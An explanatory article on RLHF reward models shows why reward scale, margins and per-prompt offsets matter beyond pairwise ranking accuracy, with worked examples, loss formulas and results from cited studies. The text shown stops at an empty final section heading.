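# Why reward scale and margin matter beyond a reward model's ranking accuracy

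## How reward models are trained, graded and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or writing well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of answers written by a language model and use them to train a reward model, which gives a score to any answer to any prompt. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher scores. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer process, post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

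In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible answers y to a prompt x. The reward model is a function r(x, y) that returns a single number as a proxy for the ground truth reward, the quality that developers care about but cannot observe directly. Benchmarks mostly grade reward models by how often they rank two answers correctly. Reinforcement learning uses the numbers themselves, so two reward models with the same grade can train a policy very differently.

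### From comparisons to scores

Each example in a preference dataset usually contains a prompt, the answer an annotator preferred, and the answer the annotator rejected. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into statistical models of choice. They are also noisy. Reasonable annotators may disagree about the same pair, and an annotator may prefer a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

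The usual statistical model is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has long served to rank players and sports teams from the results of their games. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, it gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the annotator prefers A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 2 means 88%. The formula uses only this difference, so adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities. The data therefore don't determine this constant, which can differ between prompts.

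*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) spells out assumptions under which preferences follow the Bradley-Terry curve, most of which earlier work had left unstated. The assumptions are that each answer has a fixed true utility, and that each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias and picks whichever answer then looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly; a Gaussian distribution leads to a slightly different curve, the Thurstone model. In this derivation, the margin is the difference in utility measured relative to the spread of annotators' biases. A large margin therefore means that nearly all annotators would agree, but the preferred answer may be only slightly better, as when two answers are nearly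 identical and one contains a typo.

The reward model itself is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token of the answer into a number. Training adjusts it to minimize the average, over the dataset, of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the annotators' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. A pair with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.69. If the reward model ranks the pair correctly, the loss is 0.64 at a margin of 0.1 and 0.13 at a margin of 2. If it ranks the pair incorrectly by a margin of 2, the loss is 2.13. Because the loss keeps falling as the margin on a correctly ranked pair grows, training affects the size of margins even when the labels record only which response the annotator preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this objective as requiring only correct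 rankings, which is accurate in that nobody has to supply absolute scores but leaves out the effect of margin size.

The accuracy of those margins depends on the preference data. In a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of competing language models, the Bradley-Terry model can draw on many comparisons for each competitor. Sun and colleagues cite a case with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modeling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, which is too little to estimate its score, so the network has to generalize from similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and under smoothness conditions on the true reward, the learned score differences converge to the true ones. But their error bound grows for pairs whose preference probability is close to 0 or 1, where a tiny error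 in the probability becomes a large error in the margin. They recommend comparing answers that are relatively close in quality.

### Accuracy, and three reward models that share it

Pairwise accuracy (accuracy for short) is the share of answer pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. In the formal definition of Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a pair (y, y′) counts as correct when

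sign(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) = sign(r_G(x, y) − r_G(x, y′))

where r_G is the ground truth reward and the sign function returns 1, 0 or −1. Accuracy is the expected share of correct pairs under some chosen distribution of pairs, averaged over prompts. The sign function discards the size of every margin. A correct pair counts once whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 10.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on which pairs of answers are compared. Benchmarks use a fixed collection of prompts and answers, many of them written by other language models, whereas during reinforcement learning the reward model scores only the current policy's answers to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the two sets differ substantially. Better sampling can fix this, but even with perfect sampling, accuracy leaves out the margins.

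Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with A the best and C the worst. The policy currently gives C the highest probability. Three reward models, L, S and T, score the answers as follows.

| Answer | Probability under the policy | Model L | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| C (worst) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three models rank every pair correctly, so each has an accuracy of 100%. Model S's scores are model L's divided by ten, so the two differ only in reward scale. Model T has the same highest and lowest scores as L but scores B just below A, so its margins have different relative sizes.

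Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the three models make different predictions about annotators. Model L predicts that 73% of them would choose A over B, while S and T both predict 52%. For A against C, L and T predict 88% and S predicts 55%. At most one of the three models can be right about the annotators, and measuring accuracy doesn't show which one.

### Selecting among samples

Reward scale and margin don't matter in best-of-N sampling, one common use of a reward model. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy does not change. With N = 2 in the example, A is selected if at least one sample is A, which has probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. C is selected only if both samples are C, which has probability 0.25, and B is selected with the remaining probability of 0.39. These probabilities are the same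 for L, S and T.

The reason is general. A strictly increasing function f keeps the order of any two scores, so the answer with the highest r also has the highest f(r). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express this in a formula for the expected true quality of the selected answer:

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

Here u is the quantile of an answer's score among the policy's answers to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Q(u) is the average true quality of answers at that quantile. The expression depends on the scores only through u.

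The weight N · u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1 as N grows, and at N = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Accuracy averages over all pairs, so even for best-of-N it can hide errors at the top of the ranking, where they matter most. In one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, a reward model with a rank accuracy of 0.83 still selected worse answers once N passed a certain point, because its errors were largest on bad answers and it ranked some of them at the very top. On real answers such failures were rare, and all of them occurred in code generation.

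Sun and colleagues use the same invariance to argue more broadly that a reward model only needs to be "order consistent", meaning that it puts answers in the same order as the true reward, up to noise in the labels. Any increasing transformation of the true reward would do, since it may change the implied preference probabilities but not the result of optimization. They conclude that the Bradley-Terry loss is optional, and propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins its comparison, then using the classifier's raw output as the score. They claim that order is enough in settings such as sampling-based optimization and contextual bandits (problems in which a learner picks one option for each situation). The argument holds exactly for best-of-N, but whether it extends to reinforcement learning depends on how the algorithm uses the scores.

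### Training the policy

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradient methods. The policy samples answers to a prompt and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each score, for example the average score for that prompt, and the result is the answer's advantage. Finally it changes the policy's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

advantage(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

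The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely. The advantage is a number that multiplies this direction. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Doubling the advantage doubles the length of the step, so the size of the scores affects how far the parameters move. The formula treats a whole answer as one action. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) defend this simplification in *Back to Basics* on the ground that the reward model scores only complete answers.

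Subtracting a baseline b does not bias the update, as long as b does not depend on the sampled answer. Its average contribution is b times the sum over all answers of π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x). That sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so it is zero. The baseline reduces the noise from estimating the update on a handful of samples, and it removes any constant added to every answer's score. It does not remove the scale, so if every score doubles, every advantage doubles too.

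Three algorithms recur in the literature, and for present purposes they differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns it. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, most low-variance estimates of the advantage rely on a learned value function, which for a language model means a further network that predicts the reward still to come at each token.
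- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses, for each one, the mean reward of the others.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) also samples a group of answers and, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts it, estimates the baseline from the group's scores, with no value network. The baseline is the group's mean, and the standard version then divides by the group's standard deviation, a form of reward normalization.

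Suppose four answers to a prompt score 3, 1, 1 and −1. For the first answer, RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three scores, 1/3, which gives an advantage of 2.67. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four, 1, which gives 2 before it divides by the standard deviation. For every answer in the group, RLOO's advantage is 4/3 times GRPO's before that division. Lambert shows that, without the division, the two advantages always differ only by a constant factor.

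PPO and GRPO also limit how far a single batch of samples can move the policy, by clipping the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. This could reduce the influence of large scores, but in the PPO runs of Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average. Removing it made no meaningful difference to learning, so clipping did not determine the size of the updates in those experiments.

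The reward is usually only part of what the algorithm maximizes. The full objective, averaged over prompts, is

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the expectation is over the policy's own answers and π₀ is the policy at the start of reinforcement learning. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Ahmadian and colleagues call this KL penalty crucial, because optimizing the reward model without it makes the text less coherent. In training on checkable tasks such as mathematics the penalty has become less common, and Lambert notes that many adaptations for reasoning models turn it off entirely.

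Without the penalty, the policy with the highest expected score always gives answer A, whether the scores come from L, S or T. Order alone determines this policy, as Sun and colleagues would predict, but it does not determine how quickly training approaches it or what the policy looks like on the way. With the penalty, training trades the scores off against β · KL, so the best policy also depends on how large the scores are. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) note that any increasing transformation of the reward preserves the preference ranking, but the choice of transformation changes the policy that training aims for. They ask which transformation is best.

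Models L, S and T will therefore train the policy differently, even though their accuracy and best-of-N results are identical. Unless normalization rescales the scores, S gives every answer a tenth of the advantage that L gives it, and a KL penalty tuned for L will keep the policy much closer to its starting point under S. Under T, an update raises the probability of B almost as strongly as that of A, so the policy learns to avoid C well before it learns to prefer A to B.

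## What preference training leaves undetermined: the offset of each prompt

Models L, S and T differ in the margins between answers to a single prompt. Two reward models can also agree on every margin and still give very different scores, because comparisons leave the constant added to each prompt's scores undetermined. This constant is the prompt's offset, written c(x). Take any reward model r and any function c, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers y and y′ to the same prompt,

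r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′) = (r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, y′) + c(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

The Bradley-Terry loss, the pairwise accuracy and the ranking of a prompt's answers depend only on the differences between those answers' scores, so they are the same for r and r′. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't help, since each new pair only constrains another difference within a prompt.

The problem is much smaller in the original use of the Bradley-Terry model, where all the items belong to one pool. Chains of comparisons connect every item to every other, so fixing one score fixes the rest. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that a single constraint is enough, such as requiring the scores to sum to zero. Preference datasets for language models usually compare only answers to the same prompt. No chain then connects one prompt to another,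 so a dataset with 20,000 prompts has 20,000 free constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A score of 3 doesn't show whether an answer is good unless one knows the scores of other answers to that prompt.

Training on ratings does constrain the offset. Suppose annotators give each answer a rating h, and training minimizes the squared error e² = (r − h)². Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the average of this loss over a prompt's answers into two terms, where ē is the average error:

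mean(e²) = mean((e − ē)²) + ē²

An offset shifts all errors by the same amount, so it changes ē² but not the other term. If annotators rate two answers 4 and 3 and the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the margin is right and the other term is zero, but ē² is 9. Only an offset of 3 reduces it to zero. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same for scores of 1 and 0 as for scores of 4 and 3.

A trained network has some offset for every prompt, even if the loss did not determine it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variance in scores lies between prompts for six published reward models, three trained on pairs and three on ratings. On the validation set of HelpSteer2, a collection of prompts with human-rated answers, the share was between 34% and 64% for the models' scores and about zero for the human ratings of the same answers.

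### Where the offset cancels

An offset cancels in the expected policy gradient for the same reason a baseline does. A KL penalty doesn't change this, because the offset shifts the objective by the same amount for every policy. But the cancellation is only approximate on a finite number of samples. If two answers score 11 and 10 and the algorithm has no baseline, it pushes up the probability of every answer it samples, with a weight of 10 or 11. The updates favor the better answer only when averaged over many samples.

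RLOO and GRPO remove the offset exactly, since it also shifts the mean they subtract. PPO removes it to the extent that its value function has learned to predict it. The table adds other uses of the scores, several from a similar list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski.

| Use of the scores | Effect of an offset |
|---|---|
| Ranking the answers to one prompt, best-of-N | None |
| Comparing two policies on the same prompts | None |
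| Policy gradient with RLOO's or GRPO's baseline | None |
| Policy gradient without a baseline | Zero on average, but more noise |
| Normalizing over a batch without a per-prompt baseline | Changes the size and sometimes the sign of advantages |
| Keeping the highest-scoring answers across many prompts | Changes which answers remain |
| Accepting every answer above a fixed score | Changes which answers pass |
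| Taking the minimum or median of several reward models | Can change the ranking within a prompt |

### Normalizing over a batch of prompts

Some algorithms normalize scores over a batch. Suppose a batch has two answers to each of two prompts, with scores of 1 and 0 for prompt 1 and scores of 11 and 10 for prompt 2. The margin is 1 for both prompts. The batch mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 5.02.

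| Answer | Score | Normalized over the batch | With each prompt's mean subtracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, better | 1 | −0.90 | 1 |
| Prompt 1, worse | 0 | −1.09 | −1 |
| Prompt 2, better | 11 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, worse | 10 | 0.90 | −1 |

Batch normalization gives the better answer to prompt 1 a negative advantage, so the update makes that answer less likely, and it also makes the worse answer to prompt 2 more likely. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward before normalizing gives the advantages in the last column, which have the right signs.

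The damage is somewhat smaller than the signs alone would indicate. The update pushes the worse answer to prompt 1 down harder than the better one, so if the policy can give only these two answers and both are equally likely, the better one still gains probability. But it gains only a tenth as much as it would with the prompt means subtracted, because the gap between the prompts makes the standard deviation ten times larger. If the policy samples just one answer per prompt, the update lowers the probability of whichever answer to prompt 1 it sampled. Such errors largely average out over many batches, but they add a lot of noise to each step. A real policy also has far more possible answers than samples, so pushing down everything it sampled moves probability to answers that the reward model has not scored.

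*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes normalizing over the batch in this way. Its basic algorithm works with a single answer per prompt, so there is no group from which to compute a baseline. A variant for harder tasks samples several answers and subtracts the group's mean before normalizing over the batch. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls such schemes two-step normalization.

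When a reward model is trained on comparisons, part of the difference between two prompts' scores is an offset that the preference data never determined. The policy also can't choose its prompts, so information about which prompts score higher doesn't help it. For these reward models, one of Hu and colleagues' arguments against purely per-prompt normalization is therefore weak. They argue that it rewards an answer for beating other samples for the same prompt, when it should reward answers that are good globally.

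Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered the two-prompt problem in *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever*. They trained a language model to improve document search by rewriting queries and adding text to the documents. The reward was a standard measure of search quality between 0 and 1 rather than the output of a learned reward model, but some queries were much harder than others, so difficulty acted as an offset. Under batch-wide normalization, the advantages for one query's samples were often all positive or all negative, and training achieved almost nothing. Subtracting the group mean, without dividing by the group's standard deviation, worked best. On one collection, with a keyword-based search engine, it raised search quality from 0.363 before training to 0.403.

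Hu and colleagues tested batch-wide normalization with a Bradley-Terry reward model they had trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way on 20,000 prompts, with one answer per prompt, scored 46.7 on a benchmark of difficult chat prompts. GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO 44.6, each with four answers per prompt. RLOO cancels the offset exactly but scored lowest, so offsets can't have been the main influence on these results.

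The variance shares of published reward models suggest a reason. If a share s of the variance lies between prompts, offsets and other differences between prompts inflate the batch's standard deviation by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). That factor is 10 in the two-prompt example, where s is 0.99, but only 1.2 to 1.7 for the published models, where s is between 0.34 and 0.64. Those shares come from a fixed set of answers, but a single policy's answers to a prompt may be more alike, which would raise s and make ignoring the offset more harmful.

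### Selecting answers across prompts

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, by scoring answers to many prompts and keeping the best. A prompt's offset can then move all of its answers into or out of the selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski built Poolwise to measure the result. It keeps a fixed share of the answers, 30% in the main experiments, and reports their average human rating.

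Their main training experiment compared three versions of a reward model trained on 5,239 prompts from HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in which annotators rated four answers per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The first version used the full regression loss, which pulled each prompt's average score toward its average rating. For the second, they shuffled the average ratings among the prompts. The third omitted the ē² term, which leaves the offset as free as the Bradley-Terry loss does. All three had the same base model, training answers, number of updates and random seeds. The table gives the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models on 1,123 held-out prompts, averaged over five seeds.

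| Target for each prompt's average score | Pairwise accuracy | Average rating of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.753 | 3.345 |
| Shuffled | 0.747 | 3.234 |
| Omitted | 0.761 | 3.226 |

The version without a target has the highest accuracy, but the answers it selects are rated 0.118 points lower than those selected by the version with correct targets (95% interval 0.072 to 0.160). This difference is about a quarter of the better version's gain over random selection, which gives an average rating of 2.85. The version with correct targets did better in all five seeds, and the 0.6-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern, with a difference of 0.095 points.

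A separate experiment on preference pairs from HelpSteer2 included an actual Bradley-Terry model. On a task that depends on prompt offsets, its selection was rated 0.180 points lower on average than that of a model trained with correct targets. When the models picked the best of four answers to a single prompt, where offsets don't matter, the difference was only 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

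Preference training leaves the offset undetermined, but removing it can make the selected answers less helpful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve reference answers to each prompt with two small language models and subtracted the average score of these answers from every candidate's score. This preserves every ranking within a prompt, yet it lowered the average helpfulness of the selected answers for all six published reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Between 23% and 50% of the selected answers changed. The new answers had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for the ones they replaced.

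The offsets of these models therefore contained useful information. Across prompts, a model's average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58, and subtracting the reference scores removed much of this information. This was also true of the three models trained on pairs, two of which lost the most. One plausible explanation is that a network has to score answers by features it can generalize, and features that separate good answers from bad ones within a prompt also raise the scores of a prompt whose answers are all good. The Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee this, however, and the offsets also contained errors. In one comparison on single-turn prompts from HelpSteer2, all 17 published models scored answers to longer prompts lower on average, while human ratings showed no clear difference.

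Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the HelpSteer validation prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half. But on HelpSteer2 it kept 46% to 60% of the answers for five of the six models.

All of these results concern data selection. Reinforcement learning with a group-mean baseline would produce identical updates from raw and centered scores. Even for data selection, centering has not been shown to improve the trained language model. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned one small model on answers selected by raw scores and another on answers selected by centered scores, and found no difference between the two.

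### Ways to fix the offset

The simplest corrections subtract one constant from all scores. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) describes shifting a reward model's scores so that answers written by annotators average zero, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting a running mean. Both methods can keep scores in a convenient range, but they don't change the differences between prompts, so the advantages in the two-prompt batch stay the same.

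A penalty during training can set a separate constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, needed this to combine several reward models into an ensemble. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 10 and 12. Taking the lower score for each answer gives 1 and 0, so the first answer wins. Subtract 12 from both of the second model's scores and the minimum becomes −2 and 0, so the second answer wins, although neither model has changed its preference. An average of the two models would not have this problem, since each offset adds the same amount to both answers. Eisenstein and colleagues removed the ambiguity by penalizing

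η · (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

where η is a small positive number. Scores of 11 and 10 can become 0.5 and −0.5, which brings the penalty to zero without changing the Bradley-Terry loss.

In theory the penalty leaves every margin free, so it should not reduce accuracy. But one network produces the scores for all prompts, and meeting the constraint may interfere with learning the margins. *BaseReward* (2025), on reward models for images and text, reports that benchmark performance fell as the weight of such a penalty rose from 0 to 0.1, and its final model omits the penalty. The penalty also centers every pair at zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are poor. That is good enough for making an ensemble consistent, but it is a drawback for selecting data, because it discourages the network from learning the between-prompt differences that proved useful in the Poolwise experiments.

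Subtracting the score of a reference answer suits reinforcement learning better than data selection, because the information it discards is useful for selecting data but isn't needed by the policy gradient. The algorithm ReMax, which Hu and colleagues include in their comparison, generates an additional answer by always choosing the policy's most likely next token and uses that answer's score as the baseline. This removes the offset exactly, even if the policy samples only one other answer.

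Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that an offset can harm reinforcement learning even when the algorithm has a per-prompt baseline. A reward model reads the prompt and the answer as one text, so it may attach the offset to features of the answer. Suppose the training data contains academic papers only for prompts that request papers, and short briefs only for prompts that request briefs. Then no comparison constrains the scores of papers relative to briefs. If the paper prompts happen to have the higher offset, the reward model may learn to score the paper format highly. When the policy then answers a request for a brief with a paper, the paper can score higher than a brief would. A per-prompt baseline can't remove this error, because the error is a difference between answers to the same prompt.

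Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model that predicts, from the prompt alone, the average score C of its answers. Training penalizes the squared distance of both scores from C, and reinforcement learning uses r − C. In one example, the prompt asked for an advertising slogan, and a standard reward model scored a technology article at −3.01 and an advertisement at −3.15. With the second output, the advertisement scored higher, at −4.19 against −5.76 for the article. The subtraction can't explain this reversal, because C is the same for all answers to a prompt, so the extra loss term must have changed what the network learned. For a pair with average score m and margin d, that term equals 2(m − C)² + d²/2, so it also shrinks margins, unlike the penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues.

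Ratings provide information about differences between prompts, whereas centering only sets a convention. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) obtained ratings from ordinary chatbot conversations by classifying users' follow-up messages into five levels of satisfaction. Leaving out the neutral level gave them 186,000 examples. On 948 held-out answers to different prompts, their reward model was much better than models trained on pairs at separating answers that satisfied users from answers that did not. However, this comparison favors their model because the test labels came from the same classification procedure as the training labels. In the Poolwise test, the answers their model selected had an average helpfulness of 3.24, within the range of 3.20 to 3.33 for the six other reward models.

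Peng and colleagues' training experiment does not test their claim that comparable scores are essential for stable reinforcement learning. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers and trained the policy to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest. The prompt's offset does not affect which answers this method selects. The training raised the policy's average benchmark score from 58.1 to 62.6.

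Comparisons between answers to different prompts could determine the differences between offsets too. Sun and colleagues support such comparisons, arguing that a network that predicts scores from text gains nothing from restricting pairs to a single prompt. Each comparison would also connect two prompts, and enough of them would leave only one free constant for the whole dataset. But annotators would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good piece of code, and their answers would be useful only where scores from different prompts are compared.

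## How training sets the size of margins, and whether they are calibrated

A prompt's offset cancels out of every comparison, but the size of a margin doesn't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each margin is a prediction about annotators that one can check. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B, solving the formula for the margin gives

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The margin is the log-odds of the preference, so each additional point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72. The predicted preference rate is 73% at a margin of 1, 88% at 2, and 95% at 3. Multiplying all scores by ten raises a prediction of 73% to 99.995%.

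Disagreement among annotators fixes the scale in principle. Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 of them prefer A. At a margin of d, the average loss is

−0.73 · log σ(d) − 0.27 · log σ(−d)

When 73 of 100 labels favor A, the average loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.58 at 1, 0.67 at 2 and 0.86 at 3. Its slope at margin d is σ(d) − 0.73, where σ(d) is the predicted preference rate. The slope is zero only when the predicted rate equals the observed one, at a margin of about 1. Beyond that point, a larger margin lowers the total loss on the 73 labels that favor A but raises the total loss on the other 27 by more.

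### Why margins keep growing

Most pairs in preference datasets have a single label, so the observed preference rate is either 0% or 100%, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. For a correctly ranked pair with margin d, the slope of the loss is −1 / (1 + e^d), which shrinks from −0.5 at a margin of 0 to about −0.05 at a margin of 3 but never reaches zero. If the network ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all of its scores by any constant above 1 lowers the loss on every pair. No finite scale is then optimal, so the final scale depends on when and how training stops.

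A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the margin of one pair directly, starting from 0. After n small steps with learning rate η, the margin d approximately satisfies

d + e^d = 1 + η · n

The margin is 2.2 when η · n is 10, 4.6 when it is 100, and 6.9 when it is 1,000. The implied preference rate rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, although the data still contain only one label. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. In a real network, all pairs share the same parameters, so margins don't follow this curve exactly, but longer training also increases them.

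Similar pairs can take the place of repeated labels. Suppose the dataset contains many pairs that resemble A and B, each with one label, and 73% of the labels favor the answer that resembles A. A network that can't tell these pairs apart will learn a margin near 1 for all of them. A network that can memorize each label will give large positive margins to 73% of the pairs and large negative margins to the rest. Larger networks and more epochs make memorization easier.

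Regularization stops the growth, but the size of the margin then depends on the regularization strength the developer chose instead of how much annotators disagreed. If training adds a penalty of λ · d² / 2 on the margin d to the loss for one correctly ranked pair, the margin stops growing at about 1.6 for λ = 0.1 and at about 3.4 for λ = 0.01.

### Losses that use preference strength

Many datasets also record preference strength, a label for how much better one answer is than the other. Three losses use this label to influence the margin d between the preferred and the rejected answer.

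| Loss | Formula | Values, from the strongest preference to the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −m · log σ(d) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft label | −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Meta introduced the margin loss in 2023 for its language model Llama 2. It shifts the ordinary loss curve to the right by an amount m. With m set to 3, a "significantly better" pair has a loss of 0.69 when the preferred answer scores 3 points higher, the same loss an ordinary pair has when its scores are equal. According to *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), the extra term improved the accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs whose answers were easy to separate.

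*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) proposed the scaled loss, which has the same effect as including a pair with strength label m in the dataset m times. They point out that this loss uses the label without assuming that the two scores should differ by at least m.

The margin loss and the scaled loss both keep falling as the margin grows, so neither fixes the scale, but they do change the relative sizes of margins. In the single-pair calculation, a pair with m = 3 eventually has a margin larger than that of a pair with m = 1 by about 2 points under the margin loss and about 1.1 points (the logarithm of 3) under the scaled loss. The soft-label loss is lowest at a finite margin, the log-odds of p. The four values of p in the table give margins of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. These margins don't grow with longer training, but they are only as accurate as the probabilities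 the developer picked.

Under the scaled loss, a margin is also no longer the log-odds that an annotator prefers one response to the other. Suppose 70 annotators find A slightly better and 30 find B much better. The ordinary loss favors A, with a margin of 0.85. The scaled loss counts 70 votes for A and 90 for B, so its best margin is −0.25, which favors B. A developer may still want to weight votes by strength in this way.

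Wang and colleagues compared the losses on 6,766 training pairs, starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Three to five annotators labeled most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar labels, discarded the 10% of tasks on which even these labels were far apart, and excluded the 22% whose average rounded to zero. This filtering probably helps a reward model learn to rank answers, but it removes the disagreement that would otherwise keep margins smaller.

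The table shows percent accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. In the last column, training started from a reward model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the rating model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss improved accuracy by 1.0 to 1.2 points, while the margin loss improved it by at most 0.3. Starting from the rating model helped about as much as the scaled loss. These accuracy results can't show whether strength labels made the margins themselves more accurate.

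### Adaptive margins

Strength labels cost more to collect than plain preferences, and annotators may use the categories differently. Some methods therefore estimate a margin for each pair without them. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, trained reward models for role-playing chatbots, where quality is subjective and expert labels are expensive. They replaced m in the margin loss with

M = L(rejected) − L(preferred)

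where L is the negative log-likelihood of an answer according to the reward model's own language-modeling output. If the model finds the preferred answer much more likely than the rejected one, the required margin is large. If the model finds the rejected answer more likely, M is negative and the loss tolerates a small margin, on the theory that the label may be wrong. The resulting reward model was 13% better at ranking preferences than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. ChARM also adds automatically selected and rewritten training pairs, so the adaptive margin may not account for all of the gain.

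Chittepu and colleagues ask annotators which of two preferences is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger than the preference for C over D, the current margin between C and D becomes the m in the loss for A and B. They tested this in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses β · log(π / π₀) as an answer's score. The loss requires the margin of each stronger preference to exceed that of a weaker one, but it doesn't limit how large either margin becomes. To keep training stable, they had to cap the required margins and compute them from a slowly changing copy of the policy.

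In their main experiment, they derived the comparisons from the scores in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models rate answers. One version compared every preference with two weaker ones, so that all preferences appeared equally often as the stronger of a pair. The other drew pairs of preferences at random, which gave strong preferences more weight. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation is between the learned margins and the differences in UltraFeedback scores. The win rate is against ordinary DPO, with a larger reward model as the judge.

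| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of margins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | – |
| Margins from UltraFeedback scores | 71.9% | 0.34 | 61.3% |
| Scaled loss | 72.1% | 0.34 | 53.7% |
| Preference comparisons, equal weight | 80.0% | 0.24 | 57.8% |
| Preference comparisons, random pairs | 71.1% | 0.36 | 62.4% |

The most accurate version, by 8 points, produced worse answers than the least accurate one. It gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost some on strong ones. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced its comparison labels with uninformative ones, its accuracy rose slightly, so the original gain probably came from the extra weight on weak preferences rather than from information about preference strength.

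The correlation of margins didn't reliably predict the win rate either. The scaled loss matched the margin loss on correlation but had a much lower win rate. In a smaller experiment where GPT-4.1 judged which preference was stronger, the scaled loss had the highest accuracy and the highest correlation, yet it won only 50.7% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. Training on random preference comparisons won 62.2%.

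### A statistical model of strength labels

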